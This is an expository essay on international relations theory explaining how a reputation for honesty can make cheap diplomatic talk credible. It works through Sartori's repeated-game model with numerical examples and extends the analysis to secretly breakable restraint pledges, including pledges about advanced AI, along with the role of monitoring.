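# Reputation for honesty as the source of credible diplomatic statements

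## Why a diplomatic statement is hard to believe, and what reputation could add

Governments constantly tell one another what they intend to do. A foreign minister warns that his country will fight if a neighbour crosses a border, or a president promises that hers will not build a certain weapon. In *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, a review of research, Trager (2016) defines diplomacy as speech, written or spoken, that representatives of states use to try to influence international events. Such speech takes almost no effort to produce, and the speaker often has a reason to mislead. Yet officials act on it. In earlier work on the papers of British policymakers between the Crimean War and the First World War, Trager found that about half of the inferences the policymakers drew about other countries came from diplomatic encounters.

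Political scientists have therefore tried to explain how a statement that is so easy to make can carry information between rivals. One explanation is that states want others to believe them next time. Anne Sartori was the first to formalize this idea in international relations, in 2002. She developed it for threats of war, but it is also relevant to a newer kind of statement, a government's promise to hold back on advanced AI.

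### Why words alone teach a rival little

War harms both sides, so before any war there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that each government has private information about how much it cares about the dispute and how much suffering it would bear, and its rival can only guess. If the rival asks, the answer may be false, because a government that would give way does better if others think it would fight.

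In a simple model of the problem, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with shares running from 0 to 1. A takes a share x. B either accepts, keeping 1 − x, or goes to war. In a war, A wins everything with probability p and B suffers losses of c from the fighting, so B expects 1 − p − c. B therefore accepts whenever x is no larger than p + c. If A knew c, it would take exactly p + c and there would be no war.

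Suppose p is 0.5 and B is either tough (c = 0.1) or soft (c = 0.3). A tough B lets A take any share up to 0.6, and a soft B any share up to 0.8. A can safely take 0.6, or it can take 0.8, which succeeds against a soft B but starts a war against a tough one. If A also loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.4 to A, and taking 0.8 is better for A on average whenever it thinks the chance that B is tough is below one half.

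Suppose B can speak first. If A believed the words "we are tough" and limited its demand to 0.6, a soft B would say them too, since it would then keep 0.4 instead of 0.2. Both kinds of B would make the same announcement, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves more generally that if an announcement does not itself affect either side's payoff, and A does not choose at random among demands, then A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

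Game theorists call such an announcement *cheap talk*, a message that does not directly affect anyone's payoff and matters only if it changes what the listener believes. The soft B's announcement is a *bluff*, a threat or pledge that a state does not intend to carry out. The possibility of bluffing also hurts the tough B, because A has no reason to believe it even though it is telling the truth.

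Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders had already discounted it. Three days earlier their foreign secretary, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". (American leaders made a similar mistake about China's warnings in 1950, before it entered the Korean War.)

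Leaders can also gain by seeming milder than they are. In the same crisis, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany was backing Austria, since the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor, and he pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference. The French diplomat François de Callières, writing in 1716, advised rulers to make a threat only just before striking, so that the target would have no time to find allies. Trager notes that a leader who would support an ally in war may hide this from the ally, for fear that the ally would then provoke one. A listener therefore has to allow for both overstatement and understatement, and may suspect that speakers who promise restraint are planning more than they admit.

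Cheap talk can still be useful in some settings. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Much depends on how far the speaker's and listener's interests coincide. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model a case close to a pledge of restraint, in which two states decide at the same moment whether to buy new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither buys, but would rather arm than face an armed rival unarmed. There is also a small chance that the other state will arm no matter what. Under some conditions, this small doubt makes an arms race certain. A slightly nervous state arms to be safe, its rival foresees this and arms too, and the fear spreads to states that were hardly nervous. If the chance of a determined armer is small enough, though,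 letting the two states talk first can bring the probability of a race close to zero.

In that result, talk succeeds without reputation because nearly every speaker really wants the mutual restraint it proposes. The result is much less reassuring when a state would gain most by arming while the other side holds back, which is when a promise not to arm most deserves doubt.

The usual remedy is a *costly signal*, a statement or action with a built-in burden that an insincere state would often refuse to accept. Mobilising troops is the standard example. An *audience cost* is the loss a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) built audience costs into a model of crises. His *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished "sinking" costs, as in paying for a mobilisation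 in advance, from "tying hands", as in making a threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Quek's more recent *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two further types. The researchers whom Trager surveys disagree about how much audience costs influence crises, although several experiments have found that they exist.

A government that mobilises to look serious risks the war it hoped to avoid, and a public threat makes it harder for the other side to give way without humiliation. A state that could be believed on its word alone would avoid both problems.

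### Resolve, honesty and restraint

Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, define a reputation as a belief about an actor's traits or habits based on its past behaviour. They advise writers always to specify what the reputation is for and who holds the belief. Much confusion about credibility comes from not specifying what the reputation is for.

In writing on war, "reputation" usually means a *reputation for resolve*, others' expectation that a state will fight or accept losses rather than give way. Governments have made large sacrifices to protect it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, cite a 1965 US Defense Department memo that attributed 70 percent of the justification for remaining in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. A *reputation for honesty* is others' expectation, based on past behaviour, that a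 state's next statement will be true. Dafoe and his co-authors use a similar term, "signaling reputation", which they define as a reputation for doing what one says one will do.

A state's reputations for resolve and for honesty can move in opposite directions. Suppose a neighbour claims a few fishing grounds, and the coastal state replies that it objects but will not fight over fish. The neighbour takes the grounds and the coastal state does nothing. The coastal state loses some of its reputation for resolve, because other governments will now think it less likely to fight over small things. Its reputation for honesty is intact, because it did what it said. If it later says that it will fight over a port, the earlier concession even gives others a reason to believe it, since it evidently does not threaten war over everything. If it had sworn to defend the fishing grounds and then given them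 up, it would have damaged both reputations. A state that denies any plan to attack and then attacks leaves no doubt that it is willing to fight, but its denials should no longer be trusted.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe a third kind, a *reputation for restraint*. A state earns it by keeping the agreements it extracts from others and making no further demands on those who comply. They point out that this is separate from honesty, since a state may be caught bluffing in one dispute and still keep every formal agreement it signs. Conversely, a conqueror that announces each invasion in advance is honest but has no restraint.

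Most research has been on reputation for resolve. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, complain that recent scholarship is "rather myopically oriented" toward it. Evidence that governments remember who backed down does not show that they also remember who lied.

It is also unclear whose reputation is at stake. Trager observes that international relations scholars usually attach reputations to states, while diplomats have often attached them to persons. The British diplomat Harold Nicolson, for example, wrote of a "Stock Market of diplomatic reputation" on which professionals rated one another. The difference matters a great deal for any promise that has to outlast the leader who gave it.

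### Threats and restraint pledges

A rival that doubts a threat can always test it, if it will accept the risk. If a government says "we will fight if you take the island", the rival can take the island and see whether the government fights. The outcome is usually quick and public. Many bluffs still go undiscovered because no rival dares to challenge them.

A *restraint pledge* is a state's statement that it will not build, deploy or use something. Pledges not to use a weapon are fairly easy to check, since use is hard to hide. Pledges not to build one are harder to check, because no rival can make a move that forces a breach into the open. The breach would take place on the pledging state's own territory, perhaps inside a laboratory or a data centre, so from outside a kept promise can look the same as a secretly broken one. Other governments learn the difference only through inspectors,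 intelligence, defectors or traces carelessly left in public sources. Dafoe and colleagues note that many kinds of reputation depend heavily on how far others publicly observe the behaviour. A reputation for keeping restraint pledges must be among those that depend on it most.

In the 1960s, Thomas Schelling, the economist and theorist of nuclear strategy, argued that every coercive threat needs an assurance. The threat "one more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping will save him. As Cebul and colleagues read him, the assurance is easier to believe when the threat is meant only to keep a rival where it is, because the threatener's inaction so far supports its word. When the threat is meant to make the rival move back, Schelling wrote, the assurance is harder to demonstrate in advance unless the threatener has a long record of keeping such assurances. Pauly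 (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, thinks governments still neglect assurances. By his count, US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. Estimates of how often American threats have worked range from only 18 to 31 percent. He argues that the steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the accompanying assurance less believable.

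In Cebul and colleagues' theory, a strong state's threats are more credible because it would probably win, but its assurances are less credible because it could profitably make further demands later. They do not claim to know at what point the second effect outweighs the first. They propose that a strong state should compensate for its less credible assurances with a record of restraint.

An assurance of this sort is still easier to check than a pledge not to build a technology. If the bombs fall, the target knows at once that the promise was false, but no one immediately sees a government secretly break a pledge not to build. The temptation to break such a pledge may also be greater. A bluff over an island can win the island, but secretly building what others have given up could bring a lead that outweighs any later mistrust.

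### The reputational answer

Fearon noted in a footnote that his result changes if states are likely enough to meet again, in similar enough circumstances, for reputations to form. Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) builds its theory on that possibility, using a repeated game, a model in which the same kind of encounter recurs and a state's conduct in one can affect how others treat it in later ones. When a state is caught bluffing, others discount its words for a while, and during that time it may have to fight for things that a believable statement would have secured. This prospect gives states a reason to tell the truth, even though lying is just as easy and no voter at home punishes it. It also gives them a reason to give way honestly on lesser matters so that others will take them seriously on greater ones, which Sartori's 2005 book *Deterrence by Diplomacy* compares to not crying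 wolf. Long before these models, Cardinal Richelieu held that a prince's good reputation was so important that "no possible gain could compensate for its loss".

Richelieu's claim is the doubtful one, because dishonesty sometimes gains a state a great deal. How much can a state expect to lose if others stop believing it for a time, and is that enough to keep it honest in ordinary disputes? Does the argument still hold for a pledge of restraint, when others may discover a breach late or never, and the breach may gain the state far more than a successful bluff would?

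## The repeated-game argument that honesty pays

In a repeated game, a government weighs what it gains by lying now against what it loses in later rounds. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, by McGillivray and Smith, works through the standard example, the prisoners' dilemma, in which two governments each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 2. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In a single round, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

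If the game repeats forever, each government can cooperate until the other cheats once, and then never cooperate again. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. Whether it sustains cooperation depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government puts on the next round relative to this one. Steady cooperation yields 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Cheating yields 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

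How much a government could gain by cheating matters a great deal. McGillivray and Smith calculate that if cheating yielded 10 points in one particular round, instead of 4, a government would need a discount factor of at least 0.875 to resist cheating.

Grim trigger describes diplomacy poorly because governments that lie do not lose all cooperation for good. It would also make a single misunderstanding end cooperation permanently. Sartori's penalty is milder because other governments disbelieve the liar only for a time.

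### How a dispute unfolds in Sartori's model

Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* models a world of similar states that have repeated disputes. In each period, a randomly chosen challenger wants something held by a randomly chosen defender. The disputed issue is worth between 0 and 1 to each state, with every value equally likely. Each state knows its own value but not the other's.

The dispute then has four steps. The challenger can threaten to take the issue by force. The defender replies that it will or will not fight. After hearing this, the challenger attacks or holds back. If it attacks, the defender fights or gives way.

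The issue is worth *i* to the defender and *w* to the challenger. If the challenger holds back, the defender gets *i* and the challenger gets nothing. If the challenger attacks and the defender gives way, the challenger gets *w* and the defender gets nothing. War reduces each side's payoff by *T*, and the challenger wins with probability *p*, so the expected payoff from war is *p*·*w* − *T* for the challenger and (1 − *p*)·*i* − *T* for the defender.

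The defender's reply is cheap talk, but it carries weight because challengers ignore a defender that has been caught bluffing. A defender is caught if it says it will fight and then gives way when the challenger attacks. Any challenger it meets in the next two periods ignores what it says, and after that its record is clean again.

The states in this model change partners, so the state that penalises a bluff is usually not the one that suffered from it. The penalty therefore works only if every state learns of a called bluff. Chance also sets new values for the issue at stake in every period. A defender that cared little about the last issue may care a great deal about the next, so a concession reveals nothing about its future behaviour. Sartori thereby removes reputation for resolve from the model, and the only thing that carries over from one dispute to the next is whether a state has been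 caught bluffing.

In a 2020 review of Trager's book *Diplomacy* for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Sartori explains that any theory of believable talk has to give speakers a reason to admit when they lack the quality that would get them what they want. In her own model, a state has reason to admit that it will not fight because it can still expect others to believe it later.

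### When a state bluffs and when it fights

Let V, the *value of credibility*, be the present value of what a state loses in future dealings when others catch it bluffing and ignore it for two periods. Let j be the probability that a threat from a believed defender deters the challenger. Together with the payoffs, V and j determine what a defender will do.

Suppose the defender does not care enough about the issue to go to war for it. If it admits this, the challenger takes the issue and the defender gets nothing. If it threatens anyway, the challenger holds back with probability j, and the defender keeps something worth i. With probability 1 − j the challenger attacks, the defender gives way, and it loses V. Bluffing is therefore worth j·i − (1 − j)·V, and the defender bluffs when

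j·i > (1 − j)·V, or equivalently i > (1 − j)·V / j.

A state is more tempted to bluff over things it values more, and less tempted when it has more credibility to lose or when challengers often ignore threats.

Now suppose the defender has threatened and the challenger has attacked all the same. Fighting gives the defender (1 − p)·i − T. Giving way gives it −V, since it loses the issue and its credibility. It fights when

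i > (T − V) / (1 − p).

Under these conditions, the prospect of losing credibility discourages a state from making threats over minor issues. It also makes a state that has made a threat more willing to fight, since backing down would do it more harm. Audience costs have this second effect in Fearon's theory, but here foreign governments, rather than voters, impose the penalty. If V were as large as T, a defender would fight over any issue rather than be caught bluffing.

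A defender that others already ignore has no credibility to lose, so V drops out of the condition, and the defender fights only when i > T / (1 − p).

The challenger has to guess which kind of defender it faces. If it thinks the chance of a fight is f, attacking is worth f·(p·w − T) + (1 − f)·w, which is positive when

w > f·T / (1 − f·(1 − p)).

All values of w are equally likely, so the right-hand side is also j, the chance that the challenger holds back. The value of j therefore depends on how often threatening defenders fight, and how often defenders threaten depends on j. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Here it requires values of j and V that are consistent with the behaviour they produce.

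### One row of the article, recomputed

Sartori's article includes a table of solved examples. One row sets the war cost T at 0.4 and the probability of winning p at 0.5, and lists five quantities, which she labels j, l, m, o and q. Readers can recompute each from the conditions above.

| Symbol | Meaning | Article | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Issue value above which an ignored defender fights | 0.80 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80 |
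| m | Issue value above which a believed defender carries out its threat | 0.58 | (0.4 − V) / 0.5, which makes V = 0.11 |
| l | Issue value above which a believed defender threatens | 0.25 | 0.69 × 0.11 / 0.31 = 0.245 |
| j | Chance that a believed defender's threat deters | 0.31 | 0.56 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.28) = 0.311 |
| o | Chance that a challenger holds back from an ignored defender | 0.09 | 0.2 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.1) = 0.089 |

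The small gap between 0.245 and 0.25 comes from rounding j and V before dividing.

The figures are worth checking because Sartori warns, on her MIT *Research & Publications* page, that the article's mathematics contains typos. She refers readers to the appendix of her 2005 book for the technical details. The conditions used here follow directly from the payoffs, and the five figures are consistent with them and with one another, so the typos have not affected this row.

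The 0.56 in the calculation of j is the challenger's estimate, after hearing a threat, of the probability that the defender will fight. Before the defender speaks, that estimate is 42 percent, because a believed defender fights only if it values the issue at more than 0.58. Only defenders who value the issue at more than 0.25 make threats, and they are 75 percent of all defenders. A threat therefore raises the estimate to 0.42/0.75, or 56 percent. If the defender says it will not fight, the estimate falls to zero.

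Even a rise from 42 to 56 percent changes the challenger's behaviour considerably. A threat from a believed defender deters 31 percent of challengers. A defender that others have recently caught bluffing deters only 9 percent, whatever it says, and only because there is a one in five chance that it will fight regardless.

### The trade of issues

These averages combine issues on which a state with a good record does better and issues on which it does worse. The same numbers give the following chances that the defender keeps the issue, through deterrence or by winning a war.

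| Worth of the issue to the defender | What a believed defender does | Chance it keeps the issue if believed | Chance it keeps the issue if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Says it will not fight, and gives way | 0% | 9% |
| 0.25 to 0.58 | Threatens, but gives way if attacked | 31% | 9% |
| 0.58 to 0.80 | Threatens, and fights if attacked | 65% | 9% |
| Above 0.80 | Threatens, and fights if attacked | 65% | 54% |

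A defender whose statements are believed gives up the small chance that the other side's uncertainty would let it keep issues it cares little about. In exchange, it keeps more important issues much more often. The biggest improvement is on issues worth between 0.58 and 0.80, which matter a good deal to the defender but which it would not go to war for without a reputation to protect.

Sartori (2005), in *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, calls this a "trade" of issues over time. States get their way more often on issues they consider important and concede more often on the rest, though they never negotiate the exchange. Her advice not to cry wolf therefore conflicts with the older deterrence literature, in which a state fights over small issues to show that it would fight over large ones.

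The trade does not necessarily make war less likely. In this example, the chance that a dispute ends in war is 0.42 × 0.69, about 29 percent, when the defender is believed, and 0.20 × 0.91, about 18 percent, when the defender is ignored. Believed defenders deter more challengers, but they would also fight over 42 percent of issues instead of 20 percent, and the second effect is larger.

| How the dispute ends | Defender believed | Defender ignored |
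|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 23% | 9% |
| Defender gives way | 48% | 73% |
| War | 29% | 18% |

(Deterrence accounts for 23 percent of disputes and not 31 percent because a quarter of believed defenders make no threat.)

So a reputation for honesty is valuable to the state that has it, but not necessarily good for everyone. With these payoffs, a dispute is worth about 0.14 on average to a defender who is believed and 0.05 to one who is ignored. The challenger's average falls from 0.37 to 0.25 when the defender is believed, so the challenger loses more than the defender gains. Much of the loss is the cost of the additional wars. A different war cost or different odds of winning could change this balance, but the example shows that credible diplomacy does not always lead to fewer wars.

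### How much there is to lose

The gap between 0.14 and 0.05 also helps to explain where V comes from. A state that others ignore loses about 0.09 in each dispute in which it is the defender. If it is the defender in every period and its discount factor is 0.9, the two ignored periods lower its payoff by 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.81 × 0.09, or about 0.15. The true loss is smaller, about 0.11, because a believed state goes on bluffing and sometimes loses by it. This is the value implied by the row.

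This is more than a quarter of the cost of a war, but it depends on the state being challenged constantly and caring a good deal about the future. A state that expects few disputes, or a government that expects to be out of office before the next one, has less to lose and so more reason to bluff. The loss depends on how many important conversations a state has while others are ignoring it, so two quiet years of disbelief might do it no harm.

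V also does not grow with the size of the prize in the current dispute. This matters little in Sartori's model, because no issue is worth more than 1 and wars are costly. If a single issue could be worth 10, a penalty of 0.11 would be tiny by comparison, just as a one-time temptation of 10 makes cooperation harder to sustain in the prisoners' dilemma.

### How honest the honest states are

*Deterrence by Diplomacy* describes states as using diplomacy honestly most of the time, and the example agrees, but only by a moderate margin. A defender that is believed honestly concedes the 25 percent of issues it cares least about, sincerely threatens over the 42 percent it cares most about, and bluffs over the 33 percent in between. About two-thirds of its statements are therefore true, but only 56 percent of its threats are sincere, because all its bluffs are threats.

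Challengers call many of these bluffs. In about 23 percent of disputes, a believed defender threatens, is attacked and gives way. A state that was the defender in every period would be believed for between four and five periods on average, then ignored for two before being believed again, so it would lack credibility nearly a third of the time. A called bluff is therefore routine in this model. States risk it deliberately when the odds are good enough, and it does not prove that a state has bad character. Other states expect bluffs but still listen, because a fight is somewhat more likely after a threat than after silence.

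Bluffs that succeed leave the defender's record clean. In this example most bluffs fail, because about 69 percent of challengers who hear a threat attack anyway.

Sartori assumes that the penalty lasts two periods, but nothing in the model requires that length. A bluffing state would lose roughly half as much if the penalty lasted one period and much more if it lasted five, in which case governments would bluff less often and fight more readily when challenged. The model cannot show how long real governments remember, and it does not explain how they come to agree on a length, although the penalty depends on their agreeing. If some challengers still believed a state after others had stopped, the state would lose less than V.

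### The equilibrium in which nobody listens

Even if every state is patient and everyone observes every bluff, the theory does not guarantee that diplomatic statements will be credible. Suppose challengers always ignore what defenders say. Defenders then have no reason to choose their words with care, because no one will react to them now or remember them later. Their words are therefore uninformative, and challengers are right to ignore them. No single state can improve matters by starting to speak truthfully. Defenders fight when the issue is worth more than 0.80 to them, and challengers hold back 9 percent of the time, indefinitely.

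The meaningless-talk equilibrium also makes Sartori's penalty believable. A state caught bluffing is in that equilibrium during the two periods of disbelief, and its challengers lose nothing by punishing it, since ignoring words that carry no information is their best response. (A threat to go to war with every liar would be much harder to believe, because war would hurt the punisher as well.) For the same reason, the honest equilibrium is only one possibility. The theory shows that honest diplomacy can sustain itself once states expect it, but not that they will come to expect it.

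Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, ask when an honest record guarantees a good result in every equilibrium. They write about firms and customers, but their model resembles a state dealing with a series of rivals. One patient player meets a long line of opponents, each of whom plays once. In every period the patient player privately learns something about its circumstances, announces what it intends to do, and then acts. Later opponents see whether its earlier announcements matched its actions. They think there is some chance the player is an honest type, which chooses its announcements carefully but always acts on them. Otherwise it is an opportunist, which can say and do anything.

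In their main example, a firm can supply high or low quality, and a customer wants to trust it only if it will supply high quality. In good periods, high quality is cheap, and the firm earns 1 if the customer trusts it and it delivers. In bad periods, high quality is so expensive that the firm would lose 1 even with the customer's trust, so it does best to admit that quality will be low and earn 0. If 80 percent of periods are good, a firm that always tells the truth and is believed earns 0.8 on average. A firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality has to supply it in bad periods too, so it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average.

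That comparison is the economic version of the difference between a reputation for honesty and a reputation for resolve. A state known for fighting over everything has to fight even over trivial issues to keep its reputation, while a state known for telling the truth can decide case by case whether to fight and say what it has decided. Fudenberg and colleagues add that commitments covering every future contingency are hard to describe in advance, whereas a commitment to honesty is simple.

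A very patient firm that always tells the truth can still earn 0. Suppose customers take any promise of high quality as a sign that the firm is an opportunist. An honest firm then announces and supplies low quality to avoid being taken for a liar. Customers never see an honest firm promise high quality and deliver it, so they never learn that their suspicion is wrong.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a small amount of uncertainty about what the firm can do removes these bad equilibria. Suppose that in 1 percent of periods the firm can supply only high quality, for example because an inspector is present, and in another 1 percent it can supply only low quality, for example because a worker is ill. An honest firm must then promise high quality in the periods when it can supply nothing else, so that promise can no longer be strong evidence of dishonesty. Whenever a customer disbelieves the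 promise and the firm keeps it, later customers gain evidence that the firm is honest. This can happen only a limited number of times before they are convinced, and a patient firm loses little by waiting. With the numbers above, a sufficiently patient firm earns at least 0.778 in every equilibrium, close to the full 0.8.

If the result carries over to disputes between states, honest governments would gain from others knowing that they sometimes cannot back down, or sometimes cannot fight, whatever they would prefer. Governments do face such constraints. A coalition partner may veto a war, or troops already stationed on a border may be unable to avoid one. But the theorem assumes some real chance that the speaker is the honest type, and that later opponents learn whether it kept its word. Rival governments might accept neither assumption. The model also has each opponent play only once, while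 states that meet again have their own reasons to hide what they believe.

### A record held by the country or by its leader

In Sartori's model, each state is a single actor with a single record. If reputations attach to individuals instead, as diplomats have often assumed, foreign governments may not hold a bluffer's record against their successor.

In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002), like Sartori, trace credibility to the future gains from keeping an honest record. They compare a version of their model in which the record belongs to the country with one in which it belongs to the leader, so that a new leader begins with a clean record.

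If a record of bluffing belongs to the leader rather than the country, citizens have a reason to replace a leader who has been caught, because doing so can restore their country's credibility. This is true even if they approved of the bluff and were glad that it did not end in war. If the record belongs to the country, replacing the leader does not restore credibility, because other governments will disbelieve the next one just as much.

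McGillivray and Smith apply the same reasoning to cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma and give conditions that can be checked. In their model, governments cooperate with a foreign leader unless that leader has cheated a cooperating partner, and they resume cooperation as soon as the leader is out of office. If citizens keep a leader who has cheated, they get 2 points in each later round instead of 3. If they replace the leader, they pay a one-time cost K and then get 3 again. Replacement is worth it when K is no more than δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. This threshold is 1 when δ is 0.5 and 9 when δ is 0.9. McGillivray and Smith call leaders accountable when K is below the threshold. K is usually low when citizens can remove a leader by election and high when they need a revolt or a civil war.

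An accountable leader who cheats therefore risks losing office as well as the country's future gains. If holding office is worth 10 points a round to the leader, cooperation holds whenever the discount factor is at least 1/11 (about 0.09), compared with 0.5 under ordinary grim trigger. The advantage appears only if both leaders are accountable and value office more than the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual cheating. McGillivray and Smith think politicians generally value office that much.

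Oddly, the model implies that if citizens lose less than 1 point by replacing a leader, they would benefit from a leader who cheated on their behalf and whom they then dismissed, since the cheating would gain them an extra point. Leaders refuse to do this because they would lose their jobs. Citizens might promise to compensate the leader afterwards, but foreign governments could foresee this and would not cooperate in the first place.

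Theories of audience costs depend on voters punishing a leader who breaks a promise, but it is not obvious why voters would do so if they wanted the promise broken. In the repeated-game argument, the leader's reputation gives them a reason. If foreigners hold the leader personally responsible, voters punish the leader to get rid of the foreigners' distrust.

In Sartori's example, suppose that the prospect of dismissal raises a leader's loss when a bluff is called from 0.11 to 0.20. If we solve the conditions again with the same war cost and odds, the leader threatens over issues worth more than 0.21 and fights over those worth more than 0.40. About 76 percent of threats are now sincere, up from 56 percent, and a threat deters 49 percent of challengers, up from 31 percent. The chance of war barely changes, at about 31 percent. Diplomacy becomes more effective, as Guisinger and Smith predict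 it will when leaders are accountable at home.

Sartori argues instead that states can signal to one another without domestic audience costs, because the loss of credibility abroad is enough. Her model has no voters, and nothing in it depends on whether a government can be removed. A dictatorship and a democracy with the same war costs, odds of winning and patience should therefore bluff equally often and be believed equally often. The two theories agree about regime type if foreign governments blame the country for a bluff, and differ only if they blame the leader.

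McGillivray and Smith give examples of governments that blame leaders rather than their countries. In March 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, President Clinton insisted that the United States had no quarrel with the Serbian people, only with their leadership. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his successor, although the new king had changed policy little, if at all. Jordan is the stronger example because the Gulf states backed their position with money and trade, but it is still an anecdote, and it concerns a disliked policy rather than a lie. McGillivray and Smith also explain why direct evidence is hard to find. Accountable leaders who know they would lose their jobs for cheating will seldom cheat,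 so there will be few dismissals to count.

A record of honesty that belongs to the leader supports threats better than long-term promises. A threat usually succeeds or fails while the leader who made it is still in office. A promise to give up a weapon may have to hold for decades, and each new leader would start with a fresh record, neither credited nor blamed for whether predecessors kept the promise. An outgoing leader would have the least to fear from breaking it, because they have little time left in office to lose.

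## When a restraint pledge can be broken in secret

In Sartori's model, other states learn of a called bluff at once, but a broken restraint pledge can stay secret. Deterring a secret breach therefore depends on the chance of discovery as well as the size of the penalty for dishonesty.

### The basic condition

Let g be what a government gains by secretly breaking its pledge, after subtracting the cost of the secret programme, and let d be the chance that others catch it. If they do, it loses V, the value of credibility. Breaking the pledge is then worth g − d·V on average, while keeping it leaves the government where it was. It keeps its word when

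g ≤ d·V.

Suppose a government does better by 10 in each period when others believe it than when they ignore it, and the discount factor is 0.9. If others ignore it for two periods, starting in the period after they discover it cheated, it loses 9 + 8.1, so V is about 17. If they ignore it for ten periods, V is about 59, and if they never believe it again, V is 90. The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions matter.

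With the ten-period penalty, a government that is certain to be caught keeps its pledge if the gain from breaking it is up to 59. If the chance of being caught is one half, it keeps the pledge for gains up to 29, and if the chance is one in ten, only for gains up to 6.

This condition is harsher than the one for bluffing. A defender whose bluff fails loses the disputed issue along with its credibility, but a government whose secret programme comes to light may still have the weapon. Suppose instead that discovery always forces it to dismantle everything. It then enjoys the gain only if it escapes detection, and it keeps its pledge when (1 − d)·g ≤ d·V, or

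g ≤ d·V / (1 − d).

Inspectors who find a breach early enough to undo it deter far more than inspectors who can only report it. Being able to undo the breach raises the largest gain from cheating that a state would resist from 29 to 59 when the chance of detection is one-half, and from 53 to about 528 when it is nine-tenths.

### False accusations

Monitors also make mistakes. Let f be the chance that others wrongly conclude that a government has broken its pledge when it has kept it. Keeping the pledge now costs f·V on average, and the government compares this with g − d·V. It keeps its word when

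g ≤ (d − f)·V.

Monitoring encourages honesty only through the difference between the share of cheats it catches and the share of honest governments it falsely accuses. Monitors who catch 60 percent of cheats but accuse 40 percent of honest governments give a government no more reason to be honest than monitors who catch 20 percent and make no false accusations.

Frequent false accusations also make credibility less valuable. Suppose an honest government faces a 10 percent chance of a false accusation in every period in which others believe it, and each accusation brings ten periods of disbelief. The government will be ignored about half the time, and V falls from 59 to 37. If monitors catch half of real breaches, the largest gain the government resists is then about 15. A false accusation can also help cause a real breach, because while others are ignoring the government, it has no credibility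 left to lose and its reputation gives it no reason to keep the pledge.

Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask how far concern for future credibility can replace a binding commitment. In their main example, a seller deals with a new customer each period. One product in three is high quality, and only the seller knows which. Customers want to buy only if the chance of high quality is at least one half, and the seller earns 1 from every sale. Each buyer leaves a public review, which is right with probability p. After a bad review, customers ignore the seller for a while.

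A seller with a poor product earns 1 by lying and gets a bad review with probability p, so the penalty has to be worth at least 1/p to keep him honest. But an honest seller with a good product also gets a bad review, with probability 1 − p, and pays the same penalty. His average earnings per period are

(1/3) · (1 − (1 − p)/p).

Honesty earns the seller 0.33 if reviews are always right, 0.30 if they are right 90 percent of the time, and only 0.11 if they are right 60 percent of the time. In the last case, he loses two-thirds of what honesty could earn him to punishments for lies he never told.

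A seller who could commit to a policy in advance would do better still by recommending every good product and half of the poor ones. Customers who knew this would still buy, since half of the recommended products would be good, and he would make a sale two-thirds of the time. Reputation cannot support this policy, because customers have to punish each lie by as much as the seller gains from it. Best and Quigley prove that a patient speaker can do as well as one who can commit in advance only if listeners monitor perfectly and the best policy under commitment involves no lies.

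Fully keeping a restraint pledge involves no lies, so it meets the second requirement. The first is harder to meet. A government that keeps its pledge can also be falsely accused in any period, which leaves it more exposed than the seller, who can admit that a product is poor, after which nobody buys or reviews it.

As a remedy, Best and Quigley propose a "review aggregator" that rates the seller good or bad and publishes nothing else. A good rating lasts for many periods, after which the aggregator tests the seller's whole record statistically. If he fails, the rating turns bad for a fixed time. Random errors largely cancel out over a long record, so an honest seller nearly always passes. Customers do not know when the next test will come. A 2002 US rule shared some features of this scheme. It required brokerages to disclose the overall distribution of their investment advice. "Buy" ratings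 then fell from 60 to 42 percent of recommendations, and share prices responded more strongly to the remaining ones.

An international inspectorate could work similarly by publishing only a general verdict every few years. This would suit a pledge that generates many small checks, such as regular declarations of stocks, because errors could cancel out over a long series of reports. It would be much less useful against a single hidden facility, because there would be no such series and one breach might be all the cheat needs.

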